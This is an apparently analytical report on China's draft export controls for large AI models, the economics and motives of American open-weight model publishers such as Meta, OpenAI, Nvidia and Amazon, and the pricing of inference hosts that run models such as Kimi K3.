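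| AI that generates and alters malicious code | Prohibited | |
| Models trained on "important data" and offered as a service | Restricted | Any size |
| Core technology of the largest models | Restricted | Any one of: 10^26 training calculations, 2 trillion weights, or a place in the global top ten |
| Advanced agents | Restricted | For example, able to work with at least 60 other agents at once or use at least 200 tools |
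| AI that helps find software flaws | Restricted | |
| Technology for linking and managing computing clusters | Restricted | More than 10,000 AI chips |

China's Data Security Law of 2021 defines "core data" as data that bears on matters such as national security and the lifelines of the economy, and ranks "important data" one level below it. The draft's prohibition depends on a model's training data, not on how important the model is, so it is much narrower than the prohibition on "core large models" described by one researcher quoted in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026).

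Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion weights, and Qwen3.8-Max, with 2.4 trillion, are above the size threshold, as is Baidu's closed ERNIE 5.0. DeepSeek's V4-Pro is below it, with 1.6 trillion. At roughly six calculations per token for each weight used, its initial training took about 10^25 calculations, a tenth of the compute threshold. But 荣 places it among the world's top ten models, which is enough to restrict it. The ranking test therefore matters most for efficient developers. It is also the hardest test to predict, because a model's rank on the day of export depends on what other companies have released.

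The abandoned American rule on model weights used the same figure of 10^26 calculations but exempted all published weights. The Chinese draft exempts only weights that are already public, so a new release of a restricted model would be an export that needs a licence. A ministry spokesperson said that open-source releases would qualify for automatic licensing, and that in most cases permission would be granted as soon as the company files.

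The spokesperson also said that selling access through an API, app, website or online software is not a technology export, and neither is putting a lightweight model on a customer's device. Baidu could therefore sell ERNIE 5.0 to an Indonesian bank through an API without a licence, but it would need one to install the model on the bank's servers. If Baidu ran the model on its own cloud in Indonesia, the licence could be automatic. These distinctions favour developers that sell access to their models and keep the weights. Washington's November rule, however, makes it harder for them to rent the chips they need to do this abroad.

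### Publishing a new model under the draft

Suppose a Chinese company has trained a model with 3 trillion weights and wants to put it on Hugging Face. Under the draft, the company could not export the model at all if it had trained the model on core data and offered it as a service. Otherwise, the model would still be restricted because it has more than 2 trillion weights.

Since 16 October the company has had to register the export on a ministry website before publishing, even if the export had begun before that date but was not yet complete. The registration form covers the exporter, the recipient, the destination, the technology, its use and its expected value. The ministry says it wants to learn how much demand there is for such exports and to guard against risks. Registration is not a licence, and the announcement sets no waiting period. MiniMax told the Hong Kong stock exchange on 23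 October, a week after the announcement, that it had registered the open release and foreign licensing of some of its models. 玉渊谭天's *“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026), a commentary from an account run by the state broadcaster, says DeepSeek also registered and then completed its releases.

Once the revised catalogue takes effect, the company would also need the automatic licence. The consultation closed on 15 November, and the ministries do not appear to have published a final version by early December, so registration is still the only requirement in force. Two lawyers who joined the discussions before the draft told 玉渊谭天 that companies now mainly want clearer instructions.

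The form is designed for exports with a recipient and a price, but anyone can download published weights, usually for free. The company could also publish first on ModelScope, Alibaba's platform in China. The ministry might then consider the model public, so the later upload to Hugging Face would need no licence. Or it might treat the first release as the export, since foreigners can use ModelScope too.

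It is also unclear what would count as "open source". Kimi K3's licence requires large hosts to make a separate agreement with Moonshot, which a ministry could reasonably see as an ordinary licence for foreign use. Moonshot also spent the 11 days before publishing K3 preparing the model with hosts. If a company gives unpublished weights to an American host during such a period, the technology is not yet public, and the easier treatment for open-source releases may not apply.

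The most serious uncertainty is whether the draft's prohibition on exporting AI that generates malicious code covers only tools built for that purpose or also general models that can do it. In an American developer's tests, Z.ai's newest open-weight model could build complete cyberattacks by itself. If the ministry applied the prohibition to general models, the strongest ones could be barred from export, and automatic licensing would not apply to them. The ministry's promise to support open source suggests that it intends the narrower meaning, but companies need it to confirm this in writing.

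### Does the draft close the door?

The draft alarmed foreign observers. Saillofest (2026), in *Pékin prépare un contrôle inédit sur l'exportation de ses modèles d'IA*, asked on the day of the announcement whether it meant the end of large open Chinese models. Vivek Chilukuri of CNAS saw a potential shift away from Beijing's long support for open weights. The strongest reason for concern is that publishing a leading model would require a state licence. If officials became worried, they could replace automatic approval with a slow review without a new law. The July meetings show that they have already considered barring releases. A company undecided about publishing might also prefer an API, which needs no licence.

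Chinese officials and lawyers describe a much smaller change. The ministry says the "vast majority" of AI technologies will remain freely exportable. Ren Qing, a lawyer quoted in China Daily's *Draft revision aims to better streamline tech exports* (2026), says the additions cover only core, foundational and advanced technologies. 荣 concludes that the draft would not in practice restrict the open versions of Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-Max or DeepSeek's V4-Pro.

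荣 also gives a reason to think that open releases were not the main target. In 2025 Manus, a Chinese developer of AI agents, moved its headquarters to Singapore, and that December Meta agreed to buy it for $2 billion or more. After an investigation, Chinese regulators ordered the parties to cancel the sale in April 2026, and Manus announced in August that it would stay independent. Under the October announcement, the events that require registration include the sale of technology to a foreign company and a foreign takeover of the technology's owner. These rules suggest that the government is more concerned with preventing another case like Manus than with preventing open releases like Kimi.

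The record so far supports the milder reading. Moonshot published the weights of K3.1 Pro, the strongest open-weight model, on 4 November, 19 days after registration became compulsory. Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max as a closed model on 16 November, but most earlier Max models were closed too. The automatic licence is still untested, and the assurances about it come from state media and the ministry that would issue it. Before the draft appeared, Webster argued that Beijing could already stop any Chinese company from publishing weights, by legal or other means. If so, the draft gives officials little new power beyond advance notice of each release and a standard procedure for refusing one.

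Webster expects officials to use that power only if the security risk outweighs the benefits of openness and they have no other way to reduce it. A cyberattack that used a Chinese model and damaged China's infrastructure or reputation could be enough, as could a demonstration that a model had helped design a new pathogen. Even then, they could require developers to remove dangerous material from the training data, as Moonshot did with K3.1 Pro, and still allow publication.

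### If Chinese developers stopped publishing

A halt would affect only future models, since companies keep the weights they have already downloaded. If the halt covered only the restricted models, companies that build on small Qwen models would still get new versions, unless Alibaba had trained those versions on important data.

Companies that need the strongest open-weight model would have to turn to American ones. Judging by how far Amazon's Ergo and K3.1 Pro trailed the frontier at release, the best new open-weight models would lag it by nearly four months more than they do now. Anysphere, which built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5, could reuse its own data and training methods on an American model, but it would have to test the result again and might start from a weaker base. Proprietary developers would also face less pressure to cut their prices.

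Hosts would have more to lose from a halt. Most of their open-weight business on OpenRouter depends on a few Chinese companies' next releases. Their customers could buy a newer Kimi model from Moonshot's API, but some use a host because they won't send data to a Chinese company. Moonshot would also struggle to serve them all without renting more chips abroad. A halt would therefore hurt Chinese developers too, though Alibaba the least, because it has its own cloud.

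Governments that build national models face a similar problem. Consensus Drift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* describes an index of government-backed AI projects outside the United States and China. Of the 40 language-model projects that disclose how they work, 19 build on an existing open-weight model and 4 combine this with building from scratch. The index counts all open-weight bases, not just Chinese ones, so fewer projects are exposed to a Chinese halt. Singapore's Sea-Lion is exposed, although the programme has also used American models and could return to them.

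Sharma argues that such users depend more on a supplier's next release than on the model they have. Telecoms provides a precedent. In 2006 Ethiopia accepted $1.5 billion of Chinese state credit for a network built by ZTE, and it later had to split a follow-on contract between ZTE and Huawei to regain some bargaining power. A government can replace a downloaded model more easily than a telecoms network by using an American base model for its next version, but it would have to repeat its own training and testing.

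A halt need not apply to every country. The Commerce Ministry has promised members of the World AI Cooperation Organization easier terms for technology exports needed for cooperation. Beijing could stop open releases of China's best models and still license them to friendly governments, which could run them on their own servers. It would then decide who received the next version, which would give it more leverage than public downloads do. But many of those governments were attracted to Chinese models because they could obtain them without anyone's permission, and Beijing would have to give up that advantage.

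## American open-weight models: Llama, gpt-oss, Nemotron and Amazon Ergo

Many companies that lost access to new Chinese models would be returning to American ones. In 2024 the usual choice of open-weight model was Meta's Llama. Chinese models overtook it within a year, and Meta began keeping its best models closed. Several other American companies now publish strong open-weight models, and most of them make their money from something else.

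### How Meta gained and lost the lead

Meta released the first Llama in February 2023 to approved researchers only, and someone leaked the weights within about a week. Llama 2 followed in July with a licence that allowed commercial use, though companies with more than 700 million monthly users at the time of release needed Meta's permission, which affected only a few giant rivals. The licence also banned training other models on Llama's answers. Meta dropped that ban with Llama 3.1 in July 2024, on condition that the new model's name began with "Llama".

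Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, explained the policy in an open letter that month. Meta's apps had to follow Apple's rules on the iPhone, and he did not want its AI to depend on a competitor in the same way. If many companies built on Llama, outside programmers would also improve the tools that Meta used. Publishing cost Meta no sales, because it made its money from advertising and did not sell access to models. This commercial argument was sound for as long as Meta had no model business to protect. Zuckerberg also argued that keeping weights secret would not stop China, whose spies could steal them. That argument is weak, because a theft may fail and gives the model only to the thief, while publication gives it to everyone on the same day.

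Llama's share of new derivatives peaked at 44% in August 2024. Its share of open-weight tokens on OpenRouter peaked at 37.4% in January 2025 and had fallen to zero by August 2025, according to Lambert and Brand. The OpenRouter data covered only the ten most used open-weight models each month, so some people may still have been using Llama.

Llama's decline had begun before Llama 4 came out in April 2025, because DeepSeek's V3 and R1 were already better than anything Meta had published. Llama 4 was meant to catch up with them. Meta advertised that it ranked second on the voting site Arena, but the version it had submitted was an experimental one tuned for conversation. The downloadable version later ranked 32nd. Meta also announced a much larger model, Behemoth, but never released it.

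Llama 4 also lacked a small model. Llama 3 had come in sizes that ran on a laptop or a gaming computer, but the smallest Llama 4 model had 109 billion weights. Programmers who wanted a small model either stayed with the old Llamas or moved to Qwen. Lambert and Brand's lists of the most downloaded models in May 2026 include three versions of Llama 2 and none of Llama 4. Llama 3.1 8B was still first in its class, with 152 million downloads.

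### Meta's mixture of open and closed models

In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and put its founder, Alexandr Wang, in charge of a new AI laboratory. The next month, Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it published. The laboratory's first model, Muse Spark, came out in April 2026 as a closed model, and Meta later began selling access to the Muse models through an API. Meta then had sales that open releases could reduce, which it did not have when Zuckerberg wrote his 2024 letter.

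Meta returned to publishing model weights in August with Muse Glimmer. The model has 30 billion weights, an Apache 2.0 licence, and is small enough to run on a computer with one consumer graphics chip, as Davison (2026) reports in *Meta launches open AI model*. On the same day, Zuckerberg called for changes in American policy on open-weight models, according to Scott (2026).

In October, Meta released a much larger model, Muse Spark Open. It has 816 billion weights and uses 42 billion of them for each token, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). Two Apple Mac Studio computers with 512 gigabytes of memory each can hold it, so a small office could run it without any Nvidia chips. Meta wrote its own licence for the model, with "limited commercial terms" under which many developers pay nothing. Meta kept its more advanced model,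 Muse Wonder, closed, and Wang gave security and performance as the reasons (Kitson, *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, 2026).

Meta's approach is therefore now nearly the same as Alibaba's. It releases a small model under a permissive licence and a large one under a custom licence, and does not offer its best model for download.

### What the other publishers sell

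| Model | Total weights | Used per token | Licence | What the publisher sells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b | 117 billion | 5.1 billion | Apache 2.0 | Access to stronger closed models |
| Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 30 billion | 3 billion | OpenMDW 1.1, permissive | Chips |
| Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small | 594 billion | 17 billion | Apache 2.0 | Further training of models |
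| Amazon's Ergo | 1.1 trillion | 55 billion | Amazon's own | Cloud computing |

OpenAI published gpt-oss in August 2025 in two sizes, the smaller with 21 billion weights. They were its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019. Sam Altman, its chief executive, had said after R1 appeared that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about openness. The release of the much stronger GPT-5 as a closed model two days later limited the sales OpenAI stood to lose. A bank that cannot send its files outside can run gpt-oss on its own servers and still buy GPT for the rest of its work, whereas with a Chinese model it might have bought nothing from OpenAI. Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI trained the model for biological and hacking tasks to see how dangerous a criminal could make it, and concluded that it stayed below the company's threshold for high risk.

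Nvidia has the simplest motive for giving models away, because anyone who runs one needs chips and Nvidia sells most of them. It can also design its models to suit its own hardware. Nemotron 3 Ultra, with 550 billion weights, uses NVFP4, a 4-bit number format that Nvidia's Blackwell chips process directly. Amazon says the format makes the model much faster and cheaper to host. DeepSeek's choice of number formats helps Chinese chipmakers in the same way.

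In March 2026 *Wired* reported, citing Nvidia's filings, that the company planned to spend $26 billion over five years on open-weight models, a small sum beside its annual revenue of more than $200 billion. That month Nvidia also formed the Nemotron Coalition with other developers, including Thinking Machines, Mistral and Anysphere, which makes Cursor. The members contribute data, tests and training work, and their first joint model is meant to become the basis for Nemotron 4. Reuters, citing The Information, reported that one version of Nemotron 4 will have about a trillion weights (*Nvidia building 1-trillion-parameter Nemotron 4 to rival open AI models*, 2026).

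Nvidia needs both its own models and its rivals' to succeed, because all of them run on its chips. This makes it a more dependable publisher of open-weight models than Meta, whose incentives changed when it began selling access to its models. It also lets Nvidia do well without having the best model. In Amazon's tests, Nemotron 3 Ultra solved 3.7% of the tasks in DeepSWE, a programming benchmark, while Kimi K3.1 Pro solved 77.9%.

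Thinking Machines Lab, founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, runs a service called Tinker on which customers train models further with their own data. The lab's first model, Inkling, came out in July 2026 with 975 billion weights. Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling* (2026) says that it is not the strongest model available, open or closed. The company can acknowledge this because it sells customisation, and its customers want a broad model that they can change and then keep.

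Thinking Machines Lab released Inkling 2 Small on 5 November, at first only on Tinker. It planned to publish the weights the following week, after outside experts had tested the model's safety, according to *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026). By the beginning of December Amazon was listing it among open-weight models. The company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) argues that because a developer cannot take weights back, it should ask both whether the model is safe and whether defenders are ready for it, then choose the most open form of release that the evidence supports. Moonshot's delay of 11 or 12 days was similar but served mainly to give hosts time to prepare. In both cases the developer is the only seller in the meantime, so it loses little by waiting, and a real test of the policy would be a decision not to publish a model's weights.

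### Why Amazon gave Ergo away

Amazon kept its earlier Nova models closed, in line with Matt Garman's remark about not giving away a model that cost billions. But on 1 December 2026 it published Ergo, an open-weight model and the first product of a research team formed 11 months earlier.

Amazon says in its announcement (2026) that it released Ergo's weights because customers want to run a model on their own hardware or adapt it to their data. Few will run Ergo on their own hardware, because it takes up about 550 gigabytes even at half a byte per weight. LeMagIT, in *Amazon Ergo* (2026), also expects it to be hard to run on a company's own premises. Most customers will rent it, and Amazon has made its own cloud the best place to do so. Rival hosts can download the weights, but they don't have Amazon's new chip. Ergo produces more than 400 tokens per second on Amazon's cloud, and a preview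 version on the new chip reaches 2,200, according to Millward (2026) in *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity*.

Ergo is also cheap for an American model. It costs $1 per million input tokens and $3 per million output tokens, according to *Amazon Unveils Ergo, Its First Open-Weights AI Model for Coding Agents* (Faisal, 2026). That is a third less than Alibaba's closed Qwen4-Max.

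Ergo's quality is harder to judge from Amazon's announcement, which compares it with Kimi K3.1 Pro on twelve tests. Ergo wins all three that Amazon designed, but only one of the nine public ones. Amazon argues that its private tests are more objective because no developer can have trained on them. That is a fair point about other companies' models, but the team that built Ergo also chose what the private tests measure, and presumably trained the model for similar work. On a public test of scientific tasks, Ergo solved 21.3%, K3.1 Pro 35.7% and GPT-6 Astra 67.9%.

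On an outside index of agent tasks, EconoTimes' *Amazon’s Ergo Tops U.S. Open-Weight Agent Rankings at 1,108* (2026) ranks Ergo first among American open-weight models, four points above Inkling 2 Small, but fourth among all open-weight models and 32nd overall. These rankings are consistent with the 175-day lag Raschka measured when Ergo was released.

### Adoption for a model's size

Weaker American models can still be popular. Because small models collect far more downloads than large ones, Lambert and Brand devised the Relative Adoption Metric to compare models fairly:

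RAM = D / C

D is a model's total downloads a given number of days after its release, and C is the total for the tenth-ranked model in the same size class at the same age. At 30 days, for example, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-4B had 2.4 million downloads and the tenth-ranked model in its class had 500,000, which gives a score of 4.8. Lambert and Brand use the tenth-ranked model instead of the average because one very popular model can raise a class's average about tenfold.

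| Model | Country | Size class, in billions of weights | Score after 7 days | Latest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | United States | 100–250 | 19.2 | 20.3 (180 days) |
| Nemotron 3 Super | United States | 100–250 | 17.0 | 11.0 (60 days) |
| Qwen3.5-122B | China | 100–250 | 7.4 | 6.7 (60 days) |
| MiniMax M2.1 | China | 100–250 | 4.2 | 0.8 (90 days) |
| GLM-5 | China | over 250 | 5.9 | 7.4 (90 days) |
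| Kimi K2.5 | China | over 250 | 1.6 | 9.6 (90 days) |

DeepSeek's V3.2 never reached 1, although it had 16 million downloads by May 2026, because its class contains other very popular models.

The two American scores partly reflect weak competition. In May 2026, gpt-oss-120b had the most total downloads of any model with 100 to 250 billion weights, at 37.8 million. An old Mixtral model was second with 6.1 million, and the tenth-ranked model had 3.5 million. The metric also favors recent models, because people downloaded much less when the older ones were new. But Nemotron 3 Super still did clearly better than Qwen3.5-122B, a Chinese model in the same class released within weeks of it.

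Hardware probably explains much of gpt-oss-120b's popularity. OpenAI stored most of the model's weights as 4-bit numbers, so it takes up about 60 gigabytes and fits on one Nvidia H100. A company that finds Qwen's small models too weak and can't afford a whole server to run Kimi or DeepSeek has few other choices of that size. The developer's nationality may matter too, because many American companies with that much hardware have lawyers who prefer an American model. Download counts cannot separate the two reasons.

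### What the government contributes

Neither of the last two administrations has restricted open weights. In July 2024 a Commerce Department agency under President Biden recommended monitoring the risks instead. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 made open models a goal. It says the United States needs leading open models "founded on American values" because such models could become the global standard in parts of business and research. The plan lets developers decide whether to publish their models. To help them, it proposes improving the market for compute so that start-ups and universities can buy it without long contracts. It also proposes expanding access to the National AI Research Resource, which gives researchers time on computers from agencies and companies.

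The plan came with no budget for a model. The largest public grant for one followed in August 2025, when the National Science Foundation gave $75 million and Nvidia $77 million to a project led by AI2, a research institute that publishes its data and training code along with the weights. The combined $152 million is many times the cost of the final training run of DeepSeek's V3, but Anthropic spent about that much on compute every day and a half in the third quarter of 2026. AI2's models had 14.8 million downloads between August 2025 and March 2026, compared with 30.7 million for Nvidia's. AI2's models matter mostly to scientists, who need to know what a model was trained on.

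The House committees were still recommending in November 2026 that the government fund an American open-weight programme. Procurement rules might achieve more for less money. If Congress bars Chinese models from the Pentagon's systems, every supplier that uses one will need a replacement, which Amazon, Nvidia and Meta can already offer.

### Do these models change the regional pattern?

The change has been greatest among large models. In May 2026 the ten most downloaded models with more than 250 billion weights included only two American ones, both versions of Llama 3.1 405B from 2024. By December American companies had published at least five newer models with more than 500 billion weights. They were also overtaking one another quickly. Muse Spark Open was the most capable American open-weight model on 15 October. Inkling 2 Small passed it in November with what Artificial Analysis' *Thinking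 Machines Inkling 2 Small* (2026) called the highest score of any open-weight model from outside China, and Ergo took the lead on 1 December.

Developers had not yet moved to the new American models. Chinese companies' share of the open-weight tokens on OpenRouter was higher in the eight weeks to late November, when both Muse Spark Open and Inkling 2 Small were new, than over the year as a whole. OpenRouter's customers choose largely on quality and price. Ergo competes on both, but it came out too late to be included in these figures. It could also gain many users without its usage showing up there, since Amazon's customers will mostly use it on Amazon's own cloud.

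Most downloads of Chinese models in Lambert and Brand's lists are of models with fewer than 5 billion weights, while the smallest of the new American models described here has 21 billion. Google's small Gemma models and the old Llamas are still used, and each family accounts for about a tenth of new derivatives. But a programmer who wants a recent model for a laptop will usually find a Qwen model. The publishers that have come forward since Llama's decline have little reason to compete for that programmer, because a model that runs on a laptop sells no cloud computing and few of Nvidia's expensive chips.

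## Inference hosts: companies that run other developers' models

Amazon's cloud sells access to Ergo, which Amazon built, and to Kimi K3, which Moonshot built in Beijing. An inference host can run any model whose licence allows it, so models often run in a different country from the one where they were developed. When a shop in Chicago uses K3 through Amazon, the model runs on Amazon's servers, and Moonshot earns only any share of the sale it has negotiated.

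### Who runs Kimi K3

The large American clouds (Amazon, Microsoft and Google) rent out chips and sell access to many developers' models, both open-weight and proprietary. Specialists such as Together AI, Fireworks AI and Baseten concentrate on open-weight models and customers' modified versions of them. Chinese developers sell access to their models through their own APIs. OpenRouter passes each request to a host instead of running models itself. Customers can choose the host or let OpenRouter choose one by price and speed.

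Several companies can be involved in producing a single answer. Microsoft sells K3 on its Azure cloud, but Fireworks runs it. According to Microsoft's *FW Kimi K3*, customers' data leaves Microsoft's systems, and Microsoft's usual commitments about where it processes data do not apply. Fireworks rents its chips from other companies, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Fireworks AI Wants $40 Billion. Its Last Revenue Number Is From July* (2026).

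The table combines measurements from three pages by Artificial Analysis, including *Kimi K3 (Max) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis*. The accuracy column compares each host's answers with those from Moonshot's own service.

| Host of Kimi K3 | Headquarters | Tokens per second | Accuracy | Cost per test task, low effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | China | 38 | 100% | $2.37 |
| Amazon | United States | 133 | 99% | not measured |
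| Databricks | United States | 112 | 95% | $1.86 |
| Fireworks | United States | 115 | 97% | $1.94 |
| DigitalOcean | United States | 48 | 97% | $1.93 |
| Together AI | United States | 55 | 101% | not measured |
| Nebius | Netherlands | 111 | 100% | $1.81 |

Moonshot's service was the slowest of these and failed 8.8% of requests in the tests, as one would expect from a developer short of chips. The American hosts in the table failed none. Together runs the same weights, so its score of 101% must be measurement noise, and differences of a point or two between hosts mean little.

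OpenRouter's *MoonshotAI* page listed 19 hosts selling K3 in 28 variants on 25 November. Ten variants matched Moonshot's own prices of $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. Output prices for the others ranged from $9.50 to $22.50, and the fastest variants were usually among the most expensive. OpenRouter had listed 20 hosts four days earlier, and several prices changed in between. Some of the cheaper hosts may be too small to fall under Moonshot's rule that sellers with more than $20 million in revenue need an agreement.

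A host's servers may be in a different region from its headquarters. Nebius, for example, has data centres in both Europe and the United States. OpenRouter offers a service that keeps requests inside the European Union, but K3 was not available through it in November.

### From chip rent to token price

Suppose a host rents eight chips at $3 an hour each, and together they produce 10,000 tokens a second for all its customers. The host pays $24 an hour and can sell 36 million tokens in that time, so each million costs it about $0.67. In general:

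cost per million tokens = (chips × hourly rent × 1,000,000) / (tokens per second × 3,600 × u)

Here u is the utilisation, the share of the chips' capacity that customers use. If customers use half of it, the host still pays $24 but sells 18 million tokens, so the cost doubles to $1.33 per million tokens.

The assumed speed is realistic. In March 2025 DeepSeek reported that each of its servers, with eight H800 chips, produced about 14,800 output tokens a second for V3 and R1. DeepSeek used up to 278 servers by day and fewer at night, when it gave the idle ones to its researchers. A host that does no research has to find other work for the quiet hours. The host Doubleword charges $3 per million input tokens for immediate answers from K3, but $1.50 if the customer can wait up to 24 hours.

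### Getting more tokens from each chip

To produce a token, a chip has to read the model's weights from its memory. Nvidia's H200 reads about 4.8 terabytes a second, so it takes about 15 milliseconds to read a model with 70 billion weights of one byte each. One customer alone could therefore get at most 69 tokens a second, and if the chip costs $3 an hour, a million tokens would cost about $12. If the host batches requests from 50 customers, one reading of the weights serves them all and the cost falls towards $0.24. It does not fall quite that far, because each added customer requires more arithmetic and memory.

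Batching also makes each customer wait longer. Fireworks sells an "ultra fast" version of DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash that finishes a test task in 2.6 minutes instead of 10.5, but the task costs $21.80 instead of $1.22, about 18 times as much, according to Artificial Analysis' *Fireworks*. Smaller batches probably account for much of the difference.

Storing weights in fewer bits shortens the time chips spend reading them. Artificial Analysis lists DeepInfra's version of Kimi K2.6 as 4-bit and GMI's as 8-bit, so DeepInfra's chips have about half as much to read per token. Rounding the weights can make answers worse because it discards some of what the model learned. Hosts can gain little from this with K3, whose published weights already take up only about 4 bits each.

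Agents resend earlier text at every step, and hosts can also reuse the saved results of processing it. Most of K3's hosts charge about a tenth of the normal input price for reused text, so customers save more when a host reuses more. Two hosts on OpenRouter both listed K3 input at $3 per million tokens, or $0.30 for reused text. One reused saved results for 92% of its input, so its customers paid about $0.52 per million input tokens on average (0.92 × $0.30 + 0.08 × $3). The other did so for 29%, and its customers paid about $2.20.

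Another method is to predict several tokens ahead. A small model guesses, say, the next four tokens, and the large model checks all four in one reading of its weights. The large model keeps the guesses up to the first mistake and adds one token of its own, so the text is as good as if it had worked alone. If each guess has an 80% chance of being right, one reading yields 3.4 tokens on average instead of one. Wrong guesses waste arithmetic, so the method helps least when batches are large. DeepSeek built a version into V3 that guesses one extra token. The guess is right 85% to 90% of the time, and the model generates text about 1.8 times as fast.

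Faster chips lower the cost of each token only if their speed rises by a larger proportion than their rent. A chip that rents for twice as much per hour but produces four times as many tokens halves that cost.

### Price per token and price per finished task

A model that is cheap per token can be expensive to run if it uses many tokens. In July 2026 Artificial Analysis calculated the cost of running several models on the tasks in its main index.

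| Model | Weights | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | proprietary | $2.75 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | proprietary | $1.80 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | proprietary | $1.04 |
| Kimi K3 | open | $0.94 |
| GLM-5.2 | open | $0.32 |
| Grok 4.5 | proprietary | $0.31 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | proprietary | $0.26 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | proprietary | $0.21 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | open | $0.04 |

K3's output tokens cost half as much as GPT-5.6 Sol's, but a task on K3 cost only 10% less. DeepSeek was the cheapest by far, but three proprietary models were cheaper than the open-weight GLM-5.2, so the cost comparison depends more on the particular model than on whether its weights are open.

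In a separate test of long office tasks, Artificial Analysis found that K3 cost even more than Opus 4.8, at $10.57 per task. K3 wrote about 120,000 output tokens per task, which would cost $1.80. Most of the rest must have been input, because K3 took an average of 83 turns and sent its accumulated files and results back each time. A host's ability to reuse stored text therefore affects the cost of this kind of work more than its output price does.

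The next figures show what several open-weight models cost per task on Fireworks in November. They are not comparable with July's because both the models and the test had changed.

| Model | Developer's country | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | China | 46 | $5.24 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | China | 33 | $1.22 |
| GLM-5.3 | China | 32 | $5.41 |
| MiniMax-M3.1-Flash | China | 29 | $0.50 |
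| Muse Spark Open | United States | 25 | $2.02 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | United States | 12 | $2.21 |

MiniMax's model did better than Meta's at a quarter of the cost, which helps to explain why American hosts sell so many Chinese models. Moonshot charges 30% less per task than Fireworks for its own K3.1 Pro but takes twice as long, according to Artificial Analysis' *Kimi*.

Proprietary models also vary in how many tokens they need. In September GPT-6 Astra matched Claude Fable 5.1's score using 27,000 output tokens per task at a cost of $3.26, while Fable used 78,000 and cost $7.63 (Artificial Analysis). OpenAI had priced Astra at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, 2.5 times the price of GPT-5.6 Sol.

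Failed attempts can matter more than any of these prices. PitchBook's *Anthropic Is Winning on Value Not Price* (2026) uses a task with 60,000 input and 12,000 output tokens, for which one attempt costs $0.60 with Opus 4.8. The same attempt would cost $0.36 at K3's list price. At hypothetical success rates of 90% for Opus and 75% for K3, a completed task would cost an average of $0.67 with Opus and $0.48 with K3. If each failure also cost $17 of someone's time, the figure PitchBook uses, the averages would be $2.56 and $6.15. A company may therefore pay more for a proprietary model on work where mistakes are expensive, and use an open-weight one where they are easy to spot and correct.

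### How fast costs are falling

In September 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given test score has been falling about 13-fold a year. In its example, the cost of scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science questions fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents in less than 18 months. That is a 750-fold fall, or more than 80-fold a year, so the rate for a particular skill can be far from the average. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates from 3-fold to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the test and the level of performance.

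Much of this decline comes from smaller models that match older, larger ones. In August Willison noted that Qwen3.8-27B had the same index score as GPT-5.6 Luna and was one point behind GLM-5.2, which has 753 billion weights. A host can fit a model with 27 billion weights on a single chip.

Customers' bills have not fallen at the same rate, because many customers move to the newest model. Moonshot's own output price rose from $4 per million tokens for K2.6 to $15 for K3, according to Artificial Analysis.

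### How easily customers switch

Xiaomi, which had little record in language models, released MiMo-V2-Flash in mid-December 2025. About a month later it had 27.2% of the open-weight tokens on OpenRouter, according to Lambert and Brand. Switching to it took little work, since a programmer can usually change models on OpenRouter by editing one name in the code.

But Xiaomi offered the model free for the first weeks, so the surge shows how many developers will try a free model, not how many will keep using it. The share also looks larger than it was because it counts only the ten most used models. The 27.2% is better evidence about OpenRouter's customers than about companies in general.

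Customers also move between hosts of the same model. In late November the nine K3 variants with input prices below $0.50 accounted for 59% of K3's tokens on OpenRouter, although the best-known hosts charged $3. Some of this movement is automatic, because OpenRouter sends requests to another host when one fails.

Together AI's *The Open Source AI Stack* says that customers can swap in a new open model "in minutes". Connecting to the new model is that quick, but changing the product built on it can take much longer. DoorDash estimated that replacing one model would take six months. Customised models are especially slow to replace, because the customer has to repeat the training.

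Customised models are most of the business for at least one host, Fireworks, which said in July that they accounted for more than 95% of the tokens it served, according to Nexithon Technologies. *How big is the open model economy today?* (Lambert, 2026) reports that in November Fireworks was serving more than 40 trillion tokens a day from such models. That is more than all the traffic on OpenRouter, about 30 trillion a day. OpenRouter's data suggests that customers switch freely, but it leaves out this large group, who probably do not.

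### Who earns the margin

Sean (2026), in *Who Sells AI Inference, Explained*, distinguishes the company that sells inference from the company that owns the chips. Customers pay the seller for each token or for each chip it keeps ready. The seller pays the owner rent on the capacity it has committed to, whether or not customers use it.

In the worked example, a host that sold all its tokens at $1 per million would take in $36 an hour, pay the chip owner $24 and have $12 left for staff and profit. It would owe the chip owner $24 however much it sold, so it would need to sell two-thirds of its capacity to break even. If it also owed the model's developer 30% of its sales, the most that Moonshot reportedly asks for K3, it would have only $1.20 left at full capacity and would need to sell 95% of its capacity to break even.

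Because 19 companies sell the same weights, a host cannot raise its price far without losing customers. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* says that demand for AI chips continues to exceed supply, which strengthens the position of chip owners and of Nvidia, which sells to them. The large clouds own many of their chips, so they keep the margins on both the chips and the hosting, while a specialist that rents chips keeps only the hosting margin.

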